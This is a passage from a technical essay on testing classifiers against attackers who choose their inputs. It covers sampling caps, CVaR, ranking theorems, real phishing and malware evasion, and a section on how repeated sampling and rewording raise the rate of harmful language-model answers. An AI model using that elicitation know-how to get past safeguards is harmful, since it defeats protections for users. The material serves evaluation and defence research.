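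Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images no longer looked like their labelled classes even after changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, and this presumably happens more often at 14 or 17 levels. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Le and colleagues report asking people to label the altered images, so it isn't clear how many of the extra failures are real mistakes by the classifier. A tester could limit the problem by capping the change to each image as well as the average. With a plain average limit of 8 and a cap of 16, accuracy in the five-image example would be 20% instead of 0%.

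An average limit makes more sense when nobody has to be fooled by the altered data. In *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) apply the same kind of attack to neural networks that choose trades to offset the risk of a financial contract. These networks learn from simulated price histories, and the real market will differ somewhat from the simulation. The average limit describes how wrong the simulation might be overall, and there is no reason for every price history to be wrong by the same amount. In the paper's experiments, ordinary strategies did much worse after small changes to the data distribution, while strategies trained against such changes did better on new data.

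### Training against an average limit

Training against a distributional attack is awkward because the budget links all the training images, while networks train on small batches. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the budget with a price. For each image, the attacker solves

$$\max_{x'}\;\left[\,L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\,\right],$$

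where λ is the price of changing the image. The attacker makes a larger change only if it raises the loss enough to be worth the price, so each image can be handled separately. Sinha and colleagues prove that this gives moderate robustness when the loss is smooth. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance which price corresponds to a given limit.

Staib and Jegelka kept the limit, stored a separate budget for each training image, and updated it whenever the image appeared in a batch. On MNIST, these budgets clustered more tightly around the overall limit as $p$ increased, as the theory predicts. But they tested the networks only with ordinary attacks, and ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack did best.

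Several of the researchers behind the 2023 attack later turned it into a training method. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) start with a network that already resists ordinary attacks and train it for up to 20 more passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. They use TRADES, but with distributional perturbations in its penalty. To divide the budget, they estimate the typical gradient size from a random tenth of the training images before each batch. A batch whose gradients are larger than this estimate gets a larger perturbation limit.

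The table shows the accuracy of five networks, in per cent, before and after the extra training. The distributional attack has a root-mean-square limit of 8/255.

| Original training | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019), no extra images | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| 2024 network, no extra images | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
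| 2020 network, extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 2023 network, 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

The method helped most with the two networks originally trained without extra images. They gained 7.5 and 9.7 points against the distributional attack and also improved against ordinary PGD. The other three gained only 1.2 to 4.9 points and lost 1.4 to 3.1 points against ordinary PGD. All five lost some accuracy on clean images. Bai and colleagues link the weaker results to the extra training, which used only the original CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that training from scratch against both kinds of attack might avoid the losses, but this would take far more computation.

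These gains may also be overstated. Bai and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for each network and reported the best. Some of the others did badly, and one reduced a network's accuracy under the distributional attack from 53.16% to 18.69%. They also tested the networks with the same kind of attack they had used in training. Le and colleagues later tested the original versions of the two networks with synthetic images, and their stronger attack reduced the accuracy of both to about 35%. They didn't test the versions with extra training, so it isn't known whether a gain of four or five points against the weaker attack would persist against the stronger one.

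## How low can accuracy fall when the attacker chooses the inputs?

If a network fails on even one image, an attacker who can choose inputs freely can reduce its accuracy to zero by submitting only that image. This is true of a network with 53% robust accuracy and of one with 99.99%, so worst-case accuracy is useful for comparing them only if there is a limit on how freely the attacker can choose.

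The simplest limit on the attacker is a sampling cap. A cap of 2 means the attacker can submit any one image at most twice as often as it naturally occurs. At that cap, accuracy can fall from 95.59% to 91.2% on one network and from 53.38% to 6.8% on another. At a cap of 10, it can fall to 55.9% on the first network and 0% on the second.

### Capping how often each image appears

Suppose the attacker has already perturbed the images and now chooses only how often to submit each one. The classifier classifies each perturbed image either correctly or incorrectly. Let $A$ be the robust accuracy and $e = 1-A$ the share of images misclassified.

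Under a sampling cap of $k$, no image can take up more than $k/N$ of the attempts in a test set of $N$ images. The attacker does best by submitting every failing image as often as the cap allows. The failing images then take up a share $ke$ of the attempts, and the attacker has to spend the rest on images that survive. The worst-case accuracy is therefore

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - k(1-A)\}.$$

Once $k$ reaches $1/(1-A)$, the attacker can fill every attempt with a failing image, and accuracy is zero.

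The table gives this accuracy in per cent for two of the TRADES networks that Zeng and colleagues tested, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and for the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench.

| Network | Uniform attack | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Zero from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 95.59 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 55.9 | k = 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench leader | 73.71 | 47.4 | 21.1 | 0 | k = 3.8 |
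| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.38 | 6.8 | 0 | 0 | k = 2.15 |

The exponential weights at α = 2 lowered accuracy as much as a cap of 10.9 would on MNIST, but only as much as a cap of 1.7 would on the CIFAR-10 TRADES network.

Nobody knows the right value of $k$ in general, but a tester can start from the worst acceptable result instead. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest setting the highest acceptable loss and working out how small a part of the population can be before its loss exceeds that level. Here, accuracy stays at or above a chosen minimum $B$ as long as $k$ is at most $(1-B)/(1-A)$. For a minimum of 50%, this limit is 11.3 for the MNIST network, 1.9 for the RobustBench leader and only 1.07 for the CIFAR-10 TRADES network.

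The cap also magnifies any error in measuring $A$. If a stronger attack broke another 1% of the MNIST images, accuracy at $k=10$ would fall from 55.9% to 45.9%. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the worst case calculated from it is probably too optimistic.

### The average over the worst inputs

The capped attacker's success rate is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a finance measure of the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of outcomes for a portfolio. If a failing image counts as a loss of 1 and a surviving image as a loss of 0, the classifier's error under a sampling cap of $k$ is the average loss over the worst $1/k$ of the images. At $k=10$, the worst 1,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test images consist of all 441 failures and 559 surviving images, which gives the 55.9% accuracy in the table.

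Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove that if a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, the CVaR of its errors is $\min\{1, ke\}$. They were studying people whom a model serves badly rather than attackers, but the calculation is the same. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) extends part of this to losses other than 0 and 1. If the loss is never negative and is above zero on at most $1/k$ of the inputs, CVaR is $k$ times the average loss.

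Measuring CVaR reliably takes more data than measuring an average. With 10,000 randomly chosen test images, the MNIST network's robust accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which rises to 2 points at $k=10$. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that in the worst case, estimating CVaR to a given precision takes about $k$ times as many samples as estimating the mean. Testing at high caps would therefore require far more than the usual 10,000 images.

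### Limiting how uneven the sampling is overall

A cap applies to each image separately. The alternative is to limit how far the overall mix of submitted images departs from the natural mix. This would fit an attacker who can repeat a few images very often but can't change the overall mix much.

Let $w_i$ be the frequency with which the attacker submits image $i$, divided by that image's natural frequency, so that $w_i = 1$ for every image in a uniform attack. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods for planning against the worst case, defines the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ over all the images. Suppose the attacker must keep this divergence at or below a budget $c$.

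The attacker should give every failing image the same weight, because uneven weights among the failures would use up budget without causing any more errors. The same is true of the surviving images. If the failing images have weight $1+t$, the surviving ones must have weight $1 - et/(1-e)$, so that the average weight stays at 1. The divergence is then

$$e\,t^2 + (1-e)\left(\frac{e\,t}{1-e}\right)^2 = \frac{e\,t^2}{1-e}.$$

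Setting this equal to $c$ gives $t = \sqrt{c(1-e)/e}$. The failing images take up a share $e(1+t)$ of the attempts, so the error rises from $e$ to

$$e + \sqrt{c\,e\,(1-e)}.$$

The formula holds until the surviving images' weight reaches zero, which happens at $c = A/(1-A)$. From there on, accuracy is zero.

| Network | Accuracy at c = 1 | Weight of failing images | Weight of surviving images | Zero from |
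|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TRADES | 75.1% | 5.7 | 0.79 | c = 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10, RobustBench leader | 29.7% | 2.7 | 0.40 | c = 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 3.5% | 2.1 | 0.07 | c = 1.15 |

The same budget lets the attacker favour the failures much more strongly on MNIST because there are so few of them. Oversampling 4% of the images changes the overall mix less than oversampling half of them to the same degree.

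The quantity $e(1-e)$ is the variance of a result that is 1 with probability $e$ and 0 otherwise. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives the general version of the formula, in which the worst-case average of any loss is its ordinary average plus the square root of the product of the budget and the loss's variance. This holds as long as no weight would have to be negative.

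*Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that a sampling cap of $k$ never allows a divergence above $k-1$. An attacker with a divergence budget of $c=1$ can therefore do anything an attacker with a cap of 2 can, and often more. On MNIST, the budget lowers accuracy to 75.1%, compared with 91.2% for the cap.

### Why these limits can't change which network is better

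Both formulas depend only on $A$ and the size of the limit. Under the same cap or budget, a network with higher robust accuracy therefore never does worse than one with lower robust accuracy, though both may fall to zero. The attacker's choice of images can, however, make a small gap in accuracy between them much larger.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for a family of limits in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They study distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the model that does best on the worst data distribution within a permitted set. In their version, an imaginary adversary reweights the training examples to raise the loss, and the trainer minimizes the loss on the reweighted data. The adversary doesn't perturb the examples, but the theorem about errors depends only on which examples the model gets right, so it also applies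 to results after an attack.

The family of limits uses the average of $f(w_i)$, where $f$ is any convex function (one whose graph never curves downwards) with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(w) = (w-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $f(w) = w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem covers any two models and any positive budget. If the first model's worst-case error is below 100%, it is lower than the second model's if and only if the first model's ordinary error is lower. If the first model's worst-case error is 100%, any model with the same or a higher ordinary error also has a worst-case error of 100%.

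The proof has three steps:

1. The adversary needs only two weights, one for failures and one for correct answers. Averaging the weights within each group leaves the error unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, never uses more of the budget.
2. With only two weights, the model's error rate $e$ is the only fact about the model that still matters. Two models with the same error rate must have the same worst case.
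3. If a second model fails more often, the adversary can reach the same worst-case error at a lower cost, and use what is left of the budget to raise the error further.

As an example of the third step, suppose the adversary wants half of the attempts to be failures. If 20% of the images fail, each failure needs a weight of 2.5, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.56. If 25% fail, the weight drops to 2 and the divergence to 0.33.

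Zhai and colleagues proved the matching result for sampling caps. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends it to many other ways of scoring a model, including quantiles and averages that give exponentially more weight to high losses. When each outcome can only be 0 or 1, the average determines the whole distribution, so any score that gets worse as errors become more common ranks models in the same order as the average does, apart from ties. Holland also gives examples of scores that don't behave this way, such as variance, which is as low for a model that always fails as for one that never does.

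Anyone can calculate this kind of worst-case accuracy from the published robust accuracy, without running a new experiment. It may help show how serious a 5% failure rate could be, but it can't help a tester choose between two networks.

### What can change the ranking

The theorem relies on the adversary being able to weight each example separately according to whether the classifier misclassifies it. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to this freedom, and the ranking can change when something else determines the weights.

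Zeng and colleagues compared their MNIST TRADES network with a version trained with more emphasis on low-margin images. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate under a uniform attack (95.59% to 95.20%) but much less accurate under exponential weights at α = 2 (52.15% to 66.71%). With a sampling cap of 10, the ordinary network would again be more accurate (55.9% to 52.0%).

The ranking changed because the attacker gave less extreme weights to the second network's failures, submitting them 6.9 times as often as a uniform attacker would, compared with 10.9 times for the ordinary network. This is an advantage only against an attacker who has to follow the margins. An attacker who simply submits the images that fail would do slightly better against the second network.

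**Classes and other groups.** An attacker may be able to choose only the kind of image, such as cats, and then have to take whatever cats turn up. Hu and colleagues show that with a chi-squared budget, and again as long as no weight would go below zero, the worst-case error is then

$$e + \sqrt{c \sum_g p_g\,(e_g - e)^2},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $e_g$ is the group's error. If all groups have the same error, the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. If every image is a group of its own, each $e_g$ is 0 or 1, and the formula turns back into the earlier one.

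When the attacker chooses the inputs, a network with a higher average error can still do better if its errors are spread more evenly. Hu and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, without adversarial perturbations. They compared ordinary linear classifiers with ones trained against the worst mix of classes within a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On six of the eight datasets, the classifier trained against the worst mix had a higher average error but a lower worst-case error. On one of those six, the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%, while the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%.

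The same thing happens with adversarial attacks. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) compared ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a method that samples weak classes more often. The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent and what the formula predicts for an attacker who can pick individual images with a cap of 2.

| Training | All classes | Worst class only | Any images, k = 2 |
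|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 51.4 | 23.5 | 2.8 |
| More weight on weak classes | 50.1 | 32.0 | 0.3 |

The second network is better against an attacker who can choose only a class, and the first is slightly better against one who can choose individual images. Submitting a single class requires a cap of 10, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set. At that cap, an attacker who could identify individual failures would reduce both networks' accuracy to zero. *DORO* (2021) proves in general that the error on the worst group can't exceed the CVaR for a share of the data the same size as the smallest group.

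**Limited information.** Many attackers can predict failures better than by class alone but are sometimes wrong. Li, Namkoong and Xia provide a way to describe them. Suppose the attacker sees only certain attributes of each image, such as its class, its brightness or a surrogate model's confidence in it. The attacker can then favour images whose attributes often go with failure, but can't distinguish between images with the same attributes. The worst-case error under a sampling cap is the failure rate given the attributes, averaged over the $1/k$ of images where that rate is highest. Accuracy stays at $A$ if the attributes carry no information about failure, and falls to the full worst case if they identify each image and its label exactly.

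In the streaming experiments of Mladenovic and colleagues, the attacker could choose 1,000 of 10,000 images, which amounts to a cap of 10. With perfect information, an attacker using PGD could have reduced the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 targets to zero. Guided only by a surrogate's loss, the attacker reduced accuracy to 5.8% on the robust target and 20.5% on the ordinary one, although the robust target had been much more accurate on random images.

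Li, Namkoong and Xia applied their method, without any adversarial attack, to four networks that classify satellite photographs by land use. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, 2.44, compared with 2.78 for a network built on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. But the CLIP network had the lowest estimated loss on the worst parts of the data, which they defined by details such as location and cloud cover. It was also more accurate than DenseNet IRM on photographs from later years, by 56% to 51% overall and 38% to 31% on those from Africa. This suggests that a worst-case score can reveal a weakness that average loss doesn't show, though they tested only four networks. They also used a loss that can take any positive value, so the theorem of Hu and colleagues wouldn't have ruled out a change in ranking even if the images could be chosen freely.

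How well an attacker can guess where a classifier is weak also depends on the attacker's own model. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), the adversary is a model that learns to predict where the main model makes mistakes. It can put more weight only on errors that form a pattern it can learn, and a more complex adversary can pick out smaller regions.

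The theorem also doesn't apply if the defender makes the classifier random. Zhai and colleagues imagine five networks, each with 90% accuracy, no two of which misclassify the same input. If the defender picks one of the five at random for each query, average accuracy is still 90%, but no input is misclassified more than 20% of the time. At a cap of 10, the accuracy of any one of these networks would fall to zero, while the random mixture would keep 80%.

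This would be harder to achieve under attack, because the defender would need networks that no single perturbation could fool at the same time, and adversarial images often transfer from one network to another. The attacker could also resubmit the same image and hope it reaches a different network.

### Many random tries

An attacker who needs only one success may not have to choose images at all. If the attacker draws $n$ images at random and attacks each once, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

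$$1 - A^n.$$

For the MNIST network with 95.59% robust accuracy, 50 tries give about a 90% chance of at least one success. For the CIFAR-10 TRADES network, four tries give 92%. On average, the first success takes $1/(1-A)$ tries, which is 22.7 on MNIST and 2.15 on CIFAR-10. These are also the caps at which accuracy falls to zero, because on average one in every $1/(1-A)$ images fails.

Choosing images then mainly reduces the number of attempts the attacker needs. With a sampling cap of 10, the MNIST attacker succeeds 44.1% of the time and needs only four tries for a 90% chance of success, compared with 52 for random choice. This matters if failed attempts carry a penalty. If a service blocked the attacker after five failures, random choice would succeed only 20% of the time, compared with about 95% for a cap of 10.

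The formula assumes independent outcomes. Fifty nearly identical frames from one camera would probably all survive or all fail, so they would give the attacker little more than a single try.

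## Which real attackers can choose their inputs?

Spammers, malware authors and users of language models largely choose what they submit, but someone who tampers with a car's sensor data has to work with whatever the sensors pick up. Outside research, the best-documented attackers find fragile inputs by trial and error, and there is little evidence of attackers computing margins or gradients to find them.

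### How much freedom an attacker has

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attackers by what they can submit. Their five classes fall into three groups:

- Some attackers have to alter an input they didn't pick. In the strictest version, nobody must be able to see the change. In a looser version the change can be obvious as long as the content survives, as when someone illegally streams a boxing match and crops the picture to get past a copyright filter.
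- Some can pick any input that carries certain content. A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the damage.
- Some can submit anything, or at least anything that wouldn't make an onlooker suspicious. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera whatever they like.

Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier does against the most restricted attacker in the first group, who is given a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in more than fifty papers on defences, but they couldn't find a convincing real case in which the change had to be invisible. Many of the papers imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but that attacker could knock the sign over instead.

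An attacker who can choose any input may not need to perturb it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Random CIFAR-10 test photographs would fool the ordinary network on RobustBench about once in 19 tries, and the TRADES network that Zeng and colleagues tested about once in six. Once a photograph works, the attacker can keep resubmitting it.

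Attackers need no expertise to choose inputs that fool a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, including a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They also drew a line at a random angle across MNIST digits, leaving the digits easy to read, and submitted them to the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. The median number of queries before the network made a mistake was six.

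How much an attacker gains from choosing inputs also depends on what failed attempts cost. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Who picks the input | Cost of a failed try | Does anyone notice repeated tries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam and phishing | The sender | A blocked message or account | Often, on large platforms |
| Malware | The author | Almost nothing in private tests | Not in private tests |
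| Banned images | The uploader, unless only one image will do | Possibly a ban | Probably |
| Face recognition | Whoever turns up | Possibly arrest | Yes, if guards are watching |
| Sensor data in transit | The surroundings | Possible discovery | Unclear |
| Language models | The user | Usually just another request | The provider can, but not if the user runs the model privately |

### Spam and phishing

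In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 web pages close to its decision boundary, and human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that attackers have known for decades.

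These pages were fragile inputs in much the same way as low-margin images, though their makers had probably never measured anything. A phisher who reuses whatever gets past the filter still carries out a non-uniform attack. However, the sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted as harmless, so it can't show which tactics worked best. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that some attackers may compute gradients, though no one can prove it.

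Large platforms can make it hard for attackers to learn which inputs are fragile. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the verdict depends on several layers and isn't immediate, a spammer may not know which message caused a block or whether a machine-learning model was involved.

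Spammers can get around some of this by spreading out their attempts. *Facebook Immune System*, an older account of the company's defences by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes well-funded attackers who control compromised accounts and have access to global botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

Queries are also only part of what an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners may have taken longer because they were saving queries, and a real attacker might care more about time. Most research ignores what attacks require beyond queries. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning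 that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious "watermarks", not finding an adversarial example. If an attacker kept sending the one page that worked, a defender could soon recognise and block it. In effect, this puts a sampling cap on each input, though nobody seems to have measured it.

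### Malware

Malware authors control the whole file, as long as it still runs and does its job. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that these attackers would make only small changes to a randomly chosen program.

There is good evidence that malware authors test their files to decide which to release. In May 2025, the Dutch police, working with American and Finnish authorities, shut down AVCheck, a service that showed malware developers whether various antivirus programs would detect their files. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, AVCheck was one of the largest services of its kind, and suspects in a related investigation into malware services commonly used such tools. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* reported that criminals could test their files there without alerting antivirus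 companies.

An author who tests variants privately loses little when one is caught. If a detector catches 99% of the author's new variants, the author needs about 100 private tests on average to find one that gets through, and can then send only that one to victims. Until someone updates the detector, it catches none of what the author releases, even though it caught 99% of what the author wrote. But the police statement gives no success rates, and antivirus programs don't rely only on machine learning, so it isn't clear how often criminals have beaten a learned classifier this way.

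This kind of testing doesn't require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes to a file and keep the best candidate at each step. According to the paper, such an attacker would probably follow much the same strategy as the gradient-based attack presented there.

Criminals can obtain an antivirus program and test files on it, but they usually can't do the same with a company's network monitoring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query, and that real attackers can't see the model's gradients. It describes simple changes made without any feedback as the most practical attack. It also repeats a finding from earlier work by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence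 of a real intruder using gradients.

### Banned images, face recognition and sensor data

Most of Gilmer and colleagues' examples in these areas are sketches of plausible attacks, so the evidence is weaker than for phishing or malware.

Someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network can start from whichever one is easiest to get past the classifier, while someone who wants to humiliate a particular person has far fewer pictures to choose from. The site might ban either uploader at the first attempt, which would make it hard to search for fragile images by trial and error. Other users can also report an image that gets through, so it may not stay up.

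A group trying to get past a face-recognition checkpoint can choose which member to send, an option a lone attacker doesn't have. Gilmer and colleagues imagine several people on a list of banned visitors who need to get only one of the group inside. They could send whoever the system recognises least reliably, in any disguise that doesn't alert the guards. If they couldn't test the system beforehand, they would have to guess who that was. An attacker impersonating an authorised person may find a good prosthetic mask more useful than a perturbation, because the mask could also fool a guard.

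An attacker who intercepts sensor data can choose when to act but not what the sensor sees, as in the streaming experiments of Mladenovic and colleagues. The timing may matter more than the number of errors. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies attacks on a sequence of decisions, which target the whole system's behaviour over time, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on single predictions. One wrong reading just before a car has to brake could do more damage than a hundred on an empty road, but every error counts equally in a uniform attack. Evidence of such attacks outside research seems to be scarce.

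### Language models

Language model users choose both what to ask and how to word it. Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Each request therefore has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls its elicitation probability.

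If request $i$ has probability $p_i$, and a user sends each of $n$ requests once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The average of the $p_i$ doesn't show how failures are spread across requests. Suppose two models are each tested on 1,000 requests. For one request, the first model gives a harmful answer half the time, and for the rest it never does. The second model gives a harmful answer to every request 0.05% of the time. Both have an average rate of 0.05%.

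| | Average rate | At least one harmful answer if the user sends every request once | At least one if the user sends the worst request ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in one request | 0.05% | 50% | 99.9% |
| Risk spread evenly | 0.05% | 39% | 0.5% |

With a sampling cap of 10, the success rate of an attacker who can find the worst request could rise to 0.5% on the first model but would stay at 0.05% on the second. An image classifier's robust accuracy determines its worst case under a cap, but the average success rate here does not, because each request can have any success rate between 0 and 1.

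Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. But they found cases like the second model, where the total risk was high even though no single request was especially dangerous.

They used this to forecast how the highest probability grows as users send more requests. Under their rule, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in requests. For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests produces a harmful answer once in a million tries ($10^{-6}$), and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold increase multiplies it by two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 requests would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A test with 1,000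 requests could easily miss a problem that 100,000 requests would expose.

Jones and colleagues fitted the rule to the ten highest probabilities in a small test. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The models were versions of Claude from 2024, and most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is lower than the probability of a harmful answer of any kind. The small and large sets of requests also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, and the forecasts don't allow for this.

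Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a single answer can fail to reveal. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get around safeguards, and an automatic judge marked the answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per request | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
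|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, five of the 313 requests produced a harmful answer in the ordinary test, and about 230 did when each was tried up to 10,000 times. The other 80 or so never did, which suggests that their chances of producing one are mostly below about 0.03% per try. Repetition can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was answered only a few times, but to more requests when each was answered 1,000 times.

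The two columns aren't perfectly comparable because the model always chose the most likely next word for the single answer, but chose words with some randomness for the 10,000 answers.

The second column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, those mistakes alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" answer. But for Olmo-3-7B, the judge marked any answer as harmful for only 17.9% of requests. Unless it made many more mistakes on the other models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. All five are fairly small models with downloadable weights, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026.

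Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no attempt to manipulate the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low rate of harmful answers to one wording therefore doesn't show that other wordings are safe.

Failures in which a model consumes extreme amounts of computing resources show similar variation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often these failures occur in 12 models, including two frontier models. The estimates differed substantially between models and between collections of prompts, so a model's rate means little without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

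### When a uniform attack is the right test

A uniform attack is a sensible test when the attacker can't choose the input. For example, someone streaming a particular boxing match can't swap it for one that the copyright filter handles badly. The average success rate over many matches estimates that person's chances of evading the filter, if the matches in the test resemble the ones people stream.

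When there is no attacker, a plain average is also the natural measure of how often users will encounter errors. Even Zeng and colleagues accept equal weights for ordinary training on natural data. Rare failures can still matter without an attacker. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day, it will give at least one harmful answer on about 63% of days.

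Uniform attacks are also easier to compare and reproduce. Two laboratories that run AutoAttack on the same network with the same limit should get nearly the same score. A non-uniform score also depends on a guess about the attacker, such as α or a sampling cap, and two laboratories could reasonably guess differently.

A standard test may not be realistic, though. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how robust accuracy applies to real deployments.

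Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, set out a separate view in their paper. He argued that a test should approximate the conditions a model will actually face, including how often an attacker is present. In most cases, it is too optimistic to assume that attackers never appear and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. If a share $s$ of inputs comes from attackers, the accuracy to expect is

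$$(1-s)\,C + s\,A,$$

where $C$ is accuracy on clean inputs and $A$ is accuracy under attack. In an example that Goodfellow cites, one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same calculation for CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench gives a much lower threshold. The ordinary network fails on every attacked image, and its accuracy on clean images is only 1.1 percentage points higher than the leading robust network's. The robust network therefore has the higher expected accuracy once attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. If attackers can also choose their images with a sampling cap of 2, the threshold rises only to 2.3%. With a cap of about 4 or more, they can reduce both networks' accuracy on attacked images to zero, and the robust network has no advantage in this calculation.

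The formula treats every mistake as equally harmful, which often isn't true. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email to a spam filter is worse than letting one piece of spam through.

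## Does training harder on fragile inputs help?

Reweighted adversarial training gives fragile training images more weight in the loss. On CIFAR-10 it raised weighted robust accuracy from 19.78% to 23.62%, but in a related test the gain vanished when the attacker switched to a different loss. Another reweighting method seemed far better than ordinary adversarial training, but stronger attacks showed that it was worse. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the hardest training images should get less weight.

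### Weighting the loss by the margin

Zeng and colleagues train a network against the same kind of attacker they use to test it. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. Run PGD on each image to raise $e^{-\alpha m}L$, the loss multiplied by the image's weight, where $m$ is the margin.
3. Multiply the loss on each perturbed image by $e^{-\alpha m}$, using its margin after the attack.
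4. Adjust the network to lower the total, and move on to the next batch.

At α = 2, an image with a margin of 0.86 after the attack gets a weight of 0.18, one at 0.05 gets 0.90, and one at −0.6 gets 3.3. These weights don't add up to a fixed total, so a batch with many failures changes the network more than a batch with few.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after adding the weights. The last column gives the sampling ratio, how many times more often the attacker picks a failing image than a surviving one.

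| Images | Training | Uniform attack | Non-uniform attack, α = 2 | Sampling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
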